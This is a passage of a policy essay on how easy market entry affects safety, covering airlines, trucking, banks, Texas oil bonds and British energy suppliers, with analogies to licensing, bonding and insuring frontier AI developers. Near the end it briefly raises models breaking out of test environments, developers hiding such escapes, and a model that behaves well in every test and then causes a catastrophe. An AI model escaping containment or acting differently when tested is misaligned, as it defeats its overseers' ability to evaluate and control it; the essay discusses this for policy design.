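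*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) provides better evidence of learning, based on incidents, which are dangerous events that fall short of an accident. An airline with an extra 2.5 billion miles of flying experience reported 63% fewer incidents. Rose compared each airline with its own average, so the difference can't be due to unsafe airlines leaving the industry. But experience had no clear effect on total accidents, and most of the 26 airlines she studied were not newcomers.

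In 1978, as economic entry became easier, the FAA tightened its safety requirements for commuter airlines' pilots, training and maintenance. The death rate among their passengers fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because there were fewer deaths in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather. Some operators may have improved while others left because they couldn't meet the new rules, and separating these effects would require a record for each operator.

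### Profits and accidents

More competition can also make an established airline take less care over safety. In the same 1990 study, Rose followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before, the share of revenue left after operating costs. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the accident rate was 7.4% lower. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

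The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, which suggests that the same airline took less care when it had less money. This is evidence for an incentive effect, rather than only for good managers both making money and preventing accidents. The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, where one extra percentage point of margin reduced reported incidents by 4–8%. Among the largest airlines, Rose found no clear effect on accidents, and they reported more incidents in more profitable years.

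The effect of profits on accident rates was small compared with the long-term improvement in safety. In one version of Rose's model, accident rates fell by about 7% a year regardless of profits, so one year of that decline would roughly offset the effect of a 7.6-point drop in profit margin. Profits also fall because of recessions and fuel prices, so the study doesn't directly measure the effect of new competitors. Measuring that would require each incumbent's maintenance and accident records from before and after a new competitor began flying its routes.

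A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU, whose researcher Madsen did the study, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines may be most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would be enough to reach a profit target. If so, an airline in deep financial trouble may be safer than one just short of its target.

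### New airlines in the early 1990s

Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine newer airlines. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) compared 79 airlines in their first five years with more than 200 older ones, using data from 1990 to 1994. Large airlines here are those flying aircraft with more than 30 seats, and enforcement actions range from a warning letter to the loss of a licence.

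| Rate per 100,000 departures | New | Established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large airlines: accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Large airlines: incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 |
| Large airlines: enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 |
| Commuter airlines: accidents | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Commuter airlines: incidents | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Commuter airlines: enforcement actions | 7.0 | 6.2 |

New commuter airlines were about as safe as old ones, though they had somewhat more incidents. New large airlines did much worse than old ones, but their accident rate is based on only about four accidents. The gap in enforcement actions between new and old large airlines is also misleading, because the FAA inspected the new ones about three times as often per departure and so had more chances to find violations. Per inspection, it still took about two and a half times as many actions against the new ones.

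New commuter airlines had about the same incident rate as established ones in their first year and twice that rate in their third, after which it fell. The rate for new large airlines more than tripled between the first and second years. Inexperience alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it should have made the first year the worst. FAA officials had no firm explanation, but they suspected that fleets were growing faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. If they were right, managers who knew how to run a small airline lacked experience running a larger one.

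The later fall among commuters could be due to learning, or to the worst airlines closing. GAO's averages can't show which, because they cover different airlines in each year of operation. They also hide large differences between airlines. Ten of the 29 new large airlines accounted for 74% of the enforcement actions against that group, and eight had none. A few bad companies may therefore explain much of the gap, although an airline with very few flights can also avoid enforcement actions by luck.

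### ValuJet

ValuJet started flying in October 1993 with 2 aircraft and had 47 about two years later. An FAA inspection in October 1994 found 35 violations. The two most serious were flying one aircraft with broken locks on its cargo doors and flying another on more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. The fine for these two was $8,500. Another inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations.

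Up to the end of 1994, ValuJet's incident rate was 40% above the average for new large airlines, but the FAA inspected it only about a third as often as the others. The agency began a special review in February 1996, and a preliminary report on 6 May listed 130 findings. Five days later ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board.

Oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed improperly had caught fire in the cargo hold. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the contractor, ValuJet for failing to supervise it, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. In June ValuJet agreed to stop flying.

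ValuJet had passed both entry tests, so certification alone couldn't guarantee a safe airline. But ValuJet had two aircraft when it passed, so its approval was weak evidence that the same managers could run 47. Its history fits the FAA officials' theory about rapid growth, but also fits a low-cost airline that saved money on maintenance, or one that had always been careless. One company's history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It would be more informative to compare ValuJet's maintenance spending per flight as its fleet grew with that of other new airlines growing at the same speed.

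ValuJet resumed flying on 30 September, having agreed to start with up to nine aircraft and add up to six more over the following days. This time, the government had approved it to operate at a particular size. A one-off licence for an AI laboratory could have the same flaw as ValuJet's first approval if the laboratory later used a hundred times as much compute.

An FAA review after the crash recommended closer supervision of new airlines for at least five years. GAO reported that the FAA then used a national team to help local offices assess new airlines during certification and their first year.

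Entry can also reduce the supervision of incumbents. The FAA cut its inspection force by 250 between 1981 and 1983, while the number of airlines was growing. According to GAO's 1987 report *Aviation Safety*, the FAA gave priority to certifying new airlines even as existing ones had trouble complying with the safety rules. The older airlines therefore had less reason to worry about inspections, whether or not they faced new competitors. Hiring more inspectors could prevent this incentive effect.

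### New trucking companies

Established trucking companies became less profitable after 1980. Moses and Savage report that expenses at the 20 largest companies rose from 94.0% of revenue in 1980 to 96.4% in 1985. The thinner margin gave these companies a motive to save on maintenance or push drivers harder. If they did, their own accident rates should have been higher than they would otherwise have been.

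Most of the research has instead compared new companies with old ones. In *Deregulation, New Entrants, and the Safety Learning Curve*, Corsi and Fanara (1988) found that new trucking companies had more crashes and obeyed the safety rules less often, which they attributed to inexperience. But the difference could also have arisen because careless new companies went out of business, leaving mostly safer ones to become old companies.

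A 1998 federal study found that companies with less than two years' experience had far more violations of the rules on drivers and safety management, and that violations declined steadily with experience. It found no link between a company's age and its accident rate, but a later federal study did, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. New companies may first learn to keep proper records, which would reduce violations without preventing many crashes.

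A 1999 law led to a safety programme for new trucking companies, run by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). An applicant certifies that it will obey the rules on, for example, drivers' hours, drug testing and vehicle condition. Inspectors visit within the first 18 months, and a company without basic safety controls doesn't get permanent permission to operate, as Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA toughens safety requirements* describes. Unlike an airline, a trucking company can operate for more than a year before anyone inspects it, and the certification it makes beforehand is easy.

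The FMCSA raised the pass standard around the end of 2008, but campaigners complained that it still hadn't set the minimum applicant requirements that the law called for. An advisory committee recommended testing newcomers on the safety rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Work Continues on Vetting System for New Motor Carriers* (2009). Such a test would help more with companies that didn't know the rules than with those that knowingly ignored them.

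Cantor, Corsi and Grimm (2017), in *The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program*, found that companies that had entered before the programme began had significantly better safety records than newcomers. The older companies had more experience and had already survived long enough to be counted, so the difference doesn't show that the programme failed. A fairer test would compare companies that entered just before the programme began with those that entered just after, at the same age, and would include the ones that closed.

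In 2021, new trucking registrations averaged 17,000 a month, twice as many as in 2019, and most of the increase came from companies with one truck. FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers* reports, from preliminary figures, a steady rise in crashes among companies that had entered since 2018. The 2018 entrants' safety appeared to get worse, when it should have improved if learning were the main effect. But the pandemic may have made the roads more dangerous for everybody, so these companies' crashes per mile driven need to be compared with those of older companies in the same years.

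### Chameleon carriers

Some trucking companies that look new are old ones with a bad record. When the FMCSA orders a company off the road, the owner can register again under another name. These "chameleon carriers" often keep the same trucks, managers, drivers and addresses, according to *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers* (2026).

In 2009 the GAO, by then called the Government Accountability Office, identified 20 likely cases among bus companies. One "new" company was in a church next door to the school where the banned company was based. Another, in a shop, displayed its predecessor's brochures and business cards on the counter. The GAO found that the predecessor had not paid a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations.

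This is adverse selection. A company with a good record would lose it by starting again, so a cheap new identity mainly attracts companies with bad records. Customers and insurers have trouble telling these companies from honest beginners, who may pay higher premiums as a result. Inexperience can't explain a chameleon's record, because the same people are running the same trucks.

Easy re-registration also weakens a trucking company's incentive to avoid violations. Suppose a serious violation would cost a company $40,000 in fines and higher premiums, but it could register again for $3,000 (both figures are invented). The most it could lose is then about $3,000, plus the trouble of explaining its new name to customers. For airlines, Rose cites an estimate that a carrier at fault in a fatal crash pays extra liability premiums over the next five years equal to about 90% of its annual premium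 before the crash. The airline would struggle to avoid this by changing its name, since it would have to pass certification again.

Nobody knows how many chameleon carriers there are. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) explained that the FMCSA lacked the resources to count them, because it would have to investigate tens of thousands of applicants a year and sometimes complete a legal case. The FMCSA therefore screened only bus companies and household movers, so an ordinary freight company could re-register without this check.

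Computer searches for suspicious similarities found chameleon traits in about 1.7% of 65,631 applications in 2010, or roughly 1,100 companies, up from 1.5% in 2005, according to FreightWaves' *Data helping insurers, government crack down on chameleon trucking companies*. These figures are rough, because some of the companies may have been innocent and the searches would miss well-disguised ones. But if 1.7% of newcomers crashed five times as often as the rest, they would raise the newcomers' average crash rate by only 7%. Unless chameleons are much more common than the searches found, they can't explain a large gap in crash rates between new and old companies.

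A frontier AI developer would find this trick difficult, because people would recognise its founders and probably its model. A small company that adapts open-weight models could do it more easily, and a licensing authority would need to record each applicant's owners and managers as well as its name.

The FMCSA later tested automated screening and planned to extend it to freight companies. Overdrive's *FMCSA announces rapid actions to shut down ‘chameleon carriers’* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the agency also proposed requiring each carrier to have a physical location where inspectors could see its records within 48 hours. The Department of Transportation says a new registration system called Motus includes mandatory identity checks.

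Hageman's bill, introduced in February 2026, would require a study of how common chameleon carriers are and how many deaths they have caused. If the study traced owners from one registration to the next, researchers could exclude chameleon carriers from the data on new carriers. They could then follow the carriers that are actually new, including those that fail, to see how many become safer with experience.

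## Capital requirements for American banks and Texas oil producers

The trucking studies had trouble separating careless newcomers from inexperienced ones, because new and old companies differ in many ways. Two studies of capital requirements come much closer to an experiment. In small American towns in the late nineteenth century, the law doubled the capital needed to found a bank but changed nothing for existing banks. In 2001, Texas required oil and gas producers, including those already in business, to arrange in advance for someone to pay for cleanup if they failed to do it.

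The bank study measures how incumbents behave when entry gets harder, which is an incentive effect. The oil study is largely about which companies stay in business and how much each produces, although some survivors probably became more careful too.

### Towns with just over 6,000 people

From the 1860s until 1900, the founders of a national bank (one with a federal charter) had to put up at least $50,000 of capital as shareholders in a town of up to 6,000 inhabitants, $100,000 in a town of up to 50,000 and $200,000 anywhere larger. Unlike modern capital rules, this requirement didn't limit a bank's debts in proportion to its owners' money, so a bank with $50,000 of capital could take as many deposits as people would entrust to it. But the minimum mattered to founders, because more than two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly that amount.

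*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses the jump in required capital at 6,000 inhabitants to measure the effects of making entry harder. A town's official population came from the latest census, so the requirement could change only once a decade, and existing banks kept their old minimum. Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 people in the 1870 census to 7,094 in the 1880 census. After the 1880 results came out, anyone founding a national bank there needed $100,000, but a bank that had already opened with $50,000 did not have to raise more.

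Comparing towns that have many banks with towns that have few usually reveals little about competition, because a booming town both attracts new banks and leads its existing banks to lend more. But a town of 6,100 people should be much like a town of 5,900 apart from the capital requirement.

The data support this. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth"*, reran the study and reproduced its comparison of towns within 1,000 people of the threshold. Towns on both sides averaged 1.6 national banks, and loans per inhabitant were $64 below the threshold and $63 above it. The clearest difference was that the smaller towns were in counties with more farms.

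To estimate the size of the jump, Carlson and colleagues used an equation of this form:

*y* = α + β₁*D* + β₂(*P* − 6,000) + β₃*D*(*P* − 6,000) + ε

Here *y* is an outcome over the ten years after a census, such as the number of new banks in a town, and *P* is the town's population. *D* is 1 if the town has more than 6,000 people and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation not explained by the other terms. The terms with β₂ and β₃ let the outcome change gradually with population, at a different rate on each side of the threshold. β₁ then measures the sudden change in the outcome at 6,000 people, where the capital requirement doubles.

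The period has other advantages. The United States had no deposit insurance and no central bank, so bankers had little reason to expect a rescue. Each national bank could have only one office, which made each town roughly a separate market. More than 95% of the towns in the study had just one or two national banks, so one more competitor would have made a big difference.

### Easier entry and riskier banks

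The estimates below come from the published study, as Calef and colleagues reproduced them. The averages cover all the towns or banks in the sample, and many of the towns had far fewer than 6,000 residents.

| Outcome in the ten years after a census | Effect of the higher requirement | Sample average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
| Growth of an existing bank's loans | 12 to 15 percentage points lower | 27% |
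| Existing bank's capital as a share of its assets | About 3 percentage points higher | 29% |
| Chance that an existing bank failed | 7 to 9 percentage points lower | 4% |

The higher requirement kept banks out. In an earlier draft, Carlson and colleagues showed that about one new national bank opened for every three towns just below the threshold, and one for every ten just above it. State-chartered banks, which usually needed less capital, didn't noticeably make up for the missing national banks.

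Where entry was easier, existing banks lent more, had less equity per dollar of assets and failed more often. The estimated effect on failures is larger than the average failure rate, which is possible if banks just below the threshold failed more often than average and banks just above it hardly ever failed. But the main estimate uses only about 1,100 records of banks near the threshold, or about 45 failures if 4% of those banks failed, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

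Calef and colleagues found that most of the results held up. When they dropped the top and bottom 1% of values, the effect on loan growth shrank to between 7 and 11 points and mostly lost its statistical significance. Adding controls for growth in manufacturing and farming weakened the effect on the number of new banks, partly because this left fewer towns near the threshold to compare. They reproduced the result on bank failures exactly.

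Easier entry also had benefits. Ten years later, counties with towns below the threshold had more farm output per person, which Carlson and colleagues attributed to the extra lending. A town might reasonably have accepted a somewhat higher risk of losing its bank in exchange for more credit.

### The same banks behaving differently

All these results on lending and failure are for banks that existed before the census, so reckless people founding new banks can't explain the difference in failure rates. The existing banks had all opened under the same rule, and their own capital requirement didn't change. Of the studies of deregulation covered so far, this one provides the cleanest evidence for an incentive effect.

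For the same reason, it doesn't show whether newcomers were more or less careful than the incumbents. That would require comparing the failure rates of new and old banks in the same town, at the same age if possible. Comparing newcomers on either side of the threshold wouldn't be enough, because those in the larger towns had twice the capital and fewer competitors.

The possibility of entry may have mattered as much as entry itself. Carlson and colleagues looked separately at towns where no new bank opened during the decade and found that the effect on loan growth was at least as large there. In an analysis of the 1880 census, lending also slowed soon after the results came out, before many new banks could have opened. They concluded that existing banks had been lending heavily to win customers and deter potential rivals, and eased off once the law deterred rivals for them. The comparison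 of towns without new banks is a little awkward, since a town that attracts no bank even when entry requires little capital may be unusual in other ways.

In Tsoy's model of the AI market, the threat of entry lowers a provider's fees but doesn't change its investment in safety. The banks, by contrast, seem to have responded to the threat by taking more risk. The difference may arise partly because customers in the model bear the harm and know how safe the product is, so they pay more for safety. Depositors in 1885 also bore some of the harm from a bank failure but had trouble judging how risky the bank's loans were.

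### What a bank has to lose

Carlson and colleagues explain the extra risk partly by charter value, an idea they credit to a 1990 paper by the economist Michael Keeley. A bank's charter is its permission to operate, and its charter value is the value of the profits it expects to make if it stays in business, all of which it loses if it fails. Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019) explains that depositors and others share the cost of a failure, so shareholders need something of their own to lose. Competition reduces future profits, which leaves shareholders with less to lose.

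A hypothetical bank has $50,000 of its owners' capital. With little competition, it earns $10,000 a year more than the owners could make elsewhere. At an interest rate of 5%, its charter is worth $200,000. A batch of risky loans would bring in an extra $15,000 but raise the chance of failure by 10 percentage points. Failure would cost the owners their capital and the charter, a total of $250,000, so the added risk costs them $25,000 on average, and they turn the loans down. If the threat of new banks cut the extra earnings to $3,000 a year, the charter would be worth $60,000. The same risk would then cost the owners only $11,000, and they would make the loans.

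This example also shows why it helped researchers that the higher requirement applied only to new banks. If the rule had forced the owners to raise their capital to $100,000, they would have turned down the loans even with a charter worth only $60,000, because the risk would have cost them $16,000. Researchers couldn't then have told whether existing banks were safer because they faced less competition or because their owners had more money at stake.

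An AI developer can also have a high charter value. Investors value some neolabs at billions of dollars before the companies have sold anything, and a serious accident that ended the business would destroy most of that value. If more entrants reduced the profits that each developer expected, developers would have less reason to avoid such accidents.

But the comparison with banks has limits. A nineteenth-century bank kept its charter value by surviving, whereas in a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the prize goes to whoever finishes first, so a large future profit can be a reason to take risks. A government might also rescue a developer it thought it couldn't do without, but no central bank could rescue a failing bank in Charlotte. And the bank study is about a second or third bank arriving in a small town. Frontier developers already compete with each other, so one more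 might change their behaviour less.

### The Texas law of 2001

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't pollute the soil and groundwater. A small producer can sell the oil, pay out the profits and go bankrupt before it has to pay for the plugging, so it is a clear example of Shavell's judgment-proof company. In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), Kelli Norfleet, a lawyer at the firm, points out that little money is often left by the time a bankruptcy reaches the environmental costs.

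The American Economic Association describes the Texas law as requiring producers to buy private insurance for damage that their own assets wouldn't cover. Producers commonly do this with a surety bond, in which an insurance company promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer doesn't clean up, in return for a yearly premium. Insurers base the premium on the producer's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, so a careless company with little money pays the most.

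Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas administrative records to study the effects of the requirement. Producers renewed their licences every year, in different months, and had to comply when they renewed. Similar companies therefore faced the requirement at different times, for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the law from the effect of oil price changes, which hit all producers at once.

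Among small producers, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, but Boomhower suggests that it may have caused more harm than it was worth. An earlier working paper reported that about 6% of producers left the industry, mostly small ones with worse environmental records. The published article's abstract does not give this figure, so it is best treated as provisional.

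Unlike the bank study, this one shows a selection effect. It also shows that the mix of companies can improve without many of them leaving. As an invented example, suppose small producers pump 20% of the oil and have 5 spills per million barrels, while large producers pump 80% and have 1. The average is 1.8 spills per million barrels. If the small producers' share falls to 10%, the average falls to 1.4, even if every company is only as careful as before.

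Small producers that stayed in business may well have become more careful too, since an insurer was now watching their record. The improvement among small producers as a group could come from either the worst ones leaving or the others changing. Measuring the two separately would require comparing the survivors' spills and violations before and after the law, and checking how much of the earlier pollution came from companies that left.

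The law also provides more evidence about established producers than about newcomers. A company that already owns wells has an incentive to stay and collect the income from them, whereas someone who hasn't drilled yet can invest in something else. The same requirement might therefore deter a larger share of newcomers than the share of existing producers it drove out.

### Why a bond sorts producers and a drilling rig doesn't

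Oil producers already needed capital for drilling before 2001, but this hadn't kept careless companies out. A rig costs careful and careless producers the same, as in the flat-cost example with the 100 companies, but a bond costs careless producers more because they are more likely to have to pay for a clean-up.

The following invented example compares two producers, each with only $20,000 that a court could take. The careful one expects a profit of $45,000 before any cost of pollution and has a 2% chance of causing $1m of damage. The careless one spends less on safety, so it expects a profit of $60,000, but its chance of causing the damage is 20%. The table gives the average profit of each after paying for damage or insurance:

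| Requirement | Careful producer | Careless producer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $44,600 | $56,000 |
| Equipment that costs $50,000 more | Loss of $5,400 | $6,000 |
| Insurance for the full $1m | $25,000 | Loss of $140,000 |

More expensive equipment drives out the careful producer and leaves the careless one in business. Insurance drives out the careless producer instead, because his premium is $200,000 and the careful producer's is $20,000, assuming the insurer charges only enough to cover its average costs.

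That result depends on the insurer knowing which producer is careful. If it couldn't tell and charged both the average of $110,000, neither would drill. A cash deposit avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the producers in advance. If each had to leave $1m with the state, the careful one would expect to lose $20,000 of it and the careless one $200,000. But few small producers have $1m to deposit, so the requirement would also keep out many careful ones, which was Shavell's objection to minimum assets.

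A company that owns its equipment outright has something to lose, since a court could order the equipment sold. Frontier AI developers have less to lose in this way than the price of chips might suggest, because many rent their chips, and victims can't collect money already spent on rent. If a developer has borrowed to buy chips, the lenders usually get the proceeds of a sale before any victims do.

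Bank capital is somewhere in between. If a national bank failed, its owners lost their investment and could also lose personal property worth up to the book value of their shares. The $50,000 or $100,000 capital requirement was therefore partly a bond as well as a barrier to entry.

### Bonds smaller than the bill

A bond covers the cost of plugging wells only up to the bond's amount. Texas sets that amount by the number of wells a company has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. In that article, nearly two decades after the law that Boomhower studied, Virginia Palacios of the campaign group Commission Shift says that taxpayers will end up paying to plug abandoned wells. The law could have improved the mix of producers and still left the public with a large bill.

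Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* looked at some of the largest bankruptcies of American oil and gas companies between 2018 and 2020. These companies had bonds worth $281m but estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6bn. An outside projection put the cost of cleaning up their 57,000 wells as high as $10.3bn, or about $180,000 a well, compared with about $5,000 a well in bonds. Public Citizen is a campaign group, and it chose companies that had gone bankrupt, which probably makes bonds look worse than they are on average. New owners may also take over the wells that are still profitable and eventually plug them. Even so, the gap is large for a kind of damage that engineers understand well.

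Legislators can easily set a bond too low, because producers notice the premium every year, whereas taxpayers may not notice an abandoned well for decades.

### A bond for a frontier model

A government could require an AI developer to post a bond before it trained or released a frontier model. To write the rule, it would have to settle several questions that are much easier for oil wells:

| Question | Oil well | Frontier model |
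| --- | --- | --- |
| How much might the harm cost? | Engineers can estimate the cost of plugging a well | Anything from nothing to more than any company owns |
| Who is responsible? | The company that operates the well | Possibly the developer, a business that adapted the model, a user or a thief |
| When can the developer have its money back? | Once it has plugged the well | Possibly never, if it has published the weights |
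| How can an insurer judge the risk? | From records of many similar wells | From a few developers, whose models change every few months |

Responsibility is probably the hardest question. Suppose criminals use an adapted open-weight model to shut down a hospital's computers. The state could take the original developer's bond only if the law already made the developer responsible for this kind of harm. If the state had to prove negligence first, litigation might delay collection for years. But if developers were responsible for everything anyone did with their weights, few companies could afford to publish any.

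When the bond is due would also affect which companies it kept out. A bond due before training would cover accidents inside the laboratory, such as a model breaking out of a test, but it would tie up a neolab's money when it has the least. A bond due at release would be easier to raise but would have come too late to cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. A government could require a small bond before training and a larger one as the model becomes more capable or more widely available.

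### Insurers as private regulators

Compulsory insurance would require less cash from the developer than a deposit and would give the insurer a reason to check how careful the developer was. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when compulsory insurance makes an industry safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, but the company didn't fund the research.

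Insurance can make a company less careful, as Shavell warned, but insurers can offset this by charging risky customers more, making them pay part of any loss, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Insurers can also fund safety research and spread good practices. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if these efforts prevent more harm than the coverage encourages.

Trout expects the largest potential benefit from insurance in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, which fits Shavell's view that the case for compulsory insurance is stronger when the victims aren't customers. Trout adds that overconfident founders may not take rare disasters seriously. An insurer might question them more closely because its own money would be at risk.

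Critics can cite many insurers that didn't do this. Some underpriced risks to win customers, and others encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. A developer with several insurers to choose from could pick the least demanding one, just as it could choose a lenient auditor under Anthropic's draft bill.

To prevent this, Trout proposes a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it covers. If five developers shared losses equally and one caused $10bn of insured damage, the other four would each pay $2bn, so they would have good reason to check on one another. Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure and so keep its losses within the same corporate group.

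A mutual could sort entrants effectively, but it would also give incumbents control over entry. If the law required insurance and only the mutual offered it, the mutual's refusal would keep a neolab out as surely as a government's refusal of a licence. The mutual's owners would be the neolab's competitors, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether they had rejected it for being careless or for having a better product. A government that chose this model would probably need to publish the terms of membership and let rejected companies appeal to somebody independent.

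To tell careful developers from careless ones, the insurer would also need information that developers don't normally share, including records of near-misses and access to unreleased models. Insurers have priced other unfamiliar dangers, and Trout draws on their experience with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism.

### Harm larger than any bond

The worst harm from AI could be far too large for any bond to cover, and if a disaster killed everyone, nobody could collect. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths. If a court valued each life at $10m, the damage would be $10tn and the expected harm $10bn. A developer with a $1bn bond and no other assets would expect to lose only $1m, or a ten-thousandth of the expected harm. If Safe Superintelligence posted all of the $8bn it has raised, it would have no money left for chips and would still expect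 to lose only $8m.

Insurance has the same limit, because the insurer can go bankrupt too. An insurer that promised to pay up to $10bn would expect to lose $10m on this model, so it would spend at most $10m on inspections and safety research, even if they removed the danger completely. That is ten times what the developer with the $1bn bond would spend out of self-interest, so the insurer could still help. But preventing the disaster would be worth a thousand times that $10m.

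A bond could have more effect if the developer lost part of it for dangerous conduct, before anyone got hurt. The Texas bonds work somewhat like this, since the state can use them to plug an abandoned well before it contaminates anyone's water. A frontier developer could forfeit $50m each time one of its models broke out of a test environment. If a careless developer had a 50% chance of this each year and a careful one had a 5% chance, their expected annual losses would be $25m and $2.5m. A company could afford this penalty, and forfeitures would happen often enough for insurers to learn which developers were riskier.

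If escapes were penalised, developers might hide them or run fewer tests. The state would need outside evaluators in the laboratory, and it might charge developers much less for escapes they reported themselves. Penalties would also do little about a model that behaved well in every test and then caused a catastrophe the first time it got the chance. No payment afterwards could be large enough, so a government would have to rely on deciding in advance who may train or release such a model.

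## British energy suppliers after entry was made easy

In December 2010, 12 companies sold gas or electricity to households in Great Britain, and six large ones had nearly all the customers. The number of suppliers rose to 70 by mid-2018 but fell to 23 by May 2022, when households were paying for the many suppliers that had failed. These counts come from *The energy supplier market* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

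An energy supplier buys energy on the wholesale market, pays network companies to deliver it and sends out bills. It doesn't need a power station, so the natural entry requirements are small. The regulator, Ofgem, kept the imposed requirements small too, because it wanted new firms to compete with the six dominant ones. In 2016 the competition authority reported that households were paying £1.4bn a year more than they would in a fully competitive market.

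Ofgem once asked applicants for business plans and financial statements, but it dropped most of these requirements in the early 2000s. After 2002 it formally refused no licence applications, although some applicants withdrew after a warning that it might. Intermediaries could obtain licences and sell them to newcomers, an arrangement known as "supplier in a box". The government also exempted small suppliers from some of the costs that large ones paid.

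### Growing on customers' money

Ofgem commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to find out what had gone wrong. Oxera's *Review of Ofgem's regulation of the energy supply market* (2022) describes how a supplier could grow large with very little money from its owners.

Most British households pay for energy in equal monthly instalments, although they use much more of it in winter. Suppose a new supplier signs up 100,000 households in April. Each pays £100 a month but uses only £60 of energy until the end of September. By then each household is £240 in credit, and the supplier is holding £24m of its customers' money. It will need this money in winter, when the households' energy costs more than they pay. But no rule stopped suppliers from spending the money earlier on advertising or on selling energy below cost, and relying on payments from new customers to fill the gap.

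Suppliers also collected money for renewable energy subsidies throughout the year but handed it over only once a year. Until then, they could use it to run the business.

Avro entered the market in 2016 and failed in September 2021. Its earlier accounts show how healthy such a company could look while losing money. In the 18 months to June 2019 it lost £28m, and its short-term debts exceeded its short-term assets by £27.5m. But its operations brought in £4.8m of cash, which is possible when customers pay in advance. The directors thought Avro was in a strong position, and its auditors reported no serious doubt about its survival.

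Suppliers could also grow by offering fixed prices without hedging (buying the energy in advance at a known price). An unhedged supplier can undercut its hedged rivals when wholesale prices fall, but it loses money on every customer when they rise. Some of the people Oxera interviewed called this a "free bet".

As a simplified example, suppose the owners put £1m into a supplier that has promised fixed prices to 100,000 households. Their energy would cost £500 each at today's prices, or £50m in total. Wholesale prices are equally likely to rise or fall by 20%:

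| | Prices fall | Prices rise | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners, without hedging | Gain £10m | Lose £1m | Gain £4.5m |
| Everybody else, without hedging | No change | Lose £9m | Lose £4.5m |
| Owners, with hedging | No change | No change | No change |

The gamble creates no value, but it is worth £4.5m to the owners because other people bear most of the possible loss. If the owners had £10m of their own at stake, they would gain nothing on average by gambling. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again. The owners of a bank with little capital face a similar temptation.

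Customers had little reason to avoid risky suppliers. If a supplier failed, Ofgem moved its customers to another without interrupting their supply, and from 2016 it guaranteed their credit balances. It recovered the cost through a levy on everybody's bills. A household could sensibly choose the cheapest tariff without looking at the supplier's accounts, so suppliers got no reward for being careful.

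Oxera couldn't tell from the data how many suppliers deliberately took this bet, but it found two patterns that fit the explanation. Companies tended to enter when wholesale prices were low, and the finances of failed suppliers got worse as their growth slowed.

### The collapse and the bill

Wholesale gas prices rose almost sixfold between February and December 2021. Suppliers couldn't pass on the full increase, because since 2019 Ofgem had capped the price of default tariffs, which customers usually move to when a fixed deal ends. Ofgem reset the cap only every six months, so it lagged far behind wholesale prices.

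Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 suppliers failed, including a few that served only businesses. Ofgem moved nearly 2.4 million customers from 28 of them to other companies. The 29th, Bulb, had about 1.6 million customers, and the government paid administrators to keep it running.

The National Audit Office reported Ofgem's best estimate of the cost of the other 28 failures:

| What bill payers had to cover | Estimate in May 2022 |
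| --- | --- |
| Energy that cost more than the price cap allowed | £1,993m |
| Customers' credit balances | £217m |
| The new suppliers' financing costs | £127m |
| Moving customers and other costs | £44m |
| Missed payments for renewable energy | £296m |
| Total, after rounding | £2,678m |

That was about £94 per customer, though the final figure could have been higher or lower. Bulb cost the government another £0.9bn in 2021–22, with £1.0bn budgeted for the following year, though a sale could recover some of this. Many customers of failed suppliers also lost a cheap fixed deal. Citizens Advice's *Market Meltdown* put the average increase at £30 a month for the rest of the original contract.

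The £2.7bn is a poor measure of the harm done by easy entry. Nearly three-quarters of it paid for energy at that winter's high prices, and someone would have had to buy that energy even if no supplier had failed. Oxera therefore considered part of this cost a transfer between groups of customers. It identified only £120m of the first £1.8bn of claims as direct costs that different regulation could have avoided, although it thought better rules would also have prevented some of the energy spending. Customers had also paid lower prices while the new suppliers were competing for them.

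But customers who never got the cheap deals also had to pay for the failures through the levy. Households that had never switched supplier, including many vulnerable ones, had often already been on expensive default tariffs for years.

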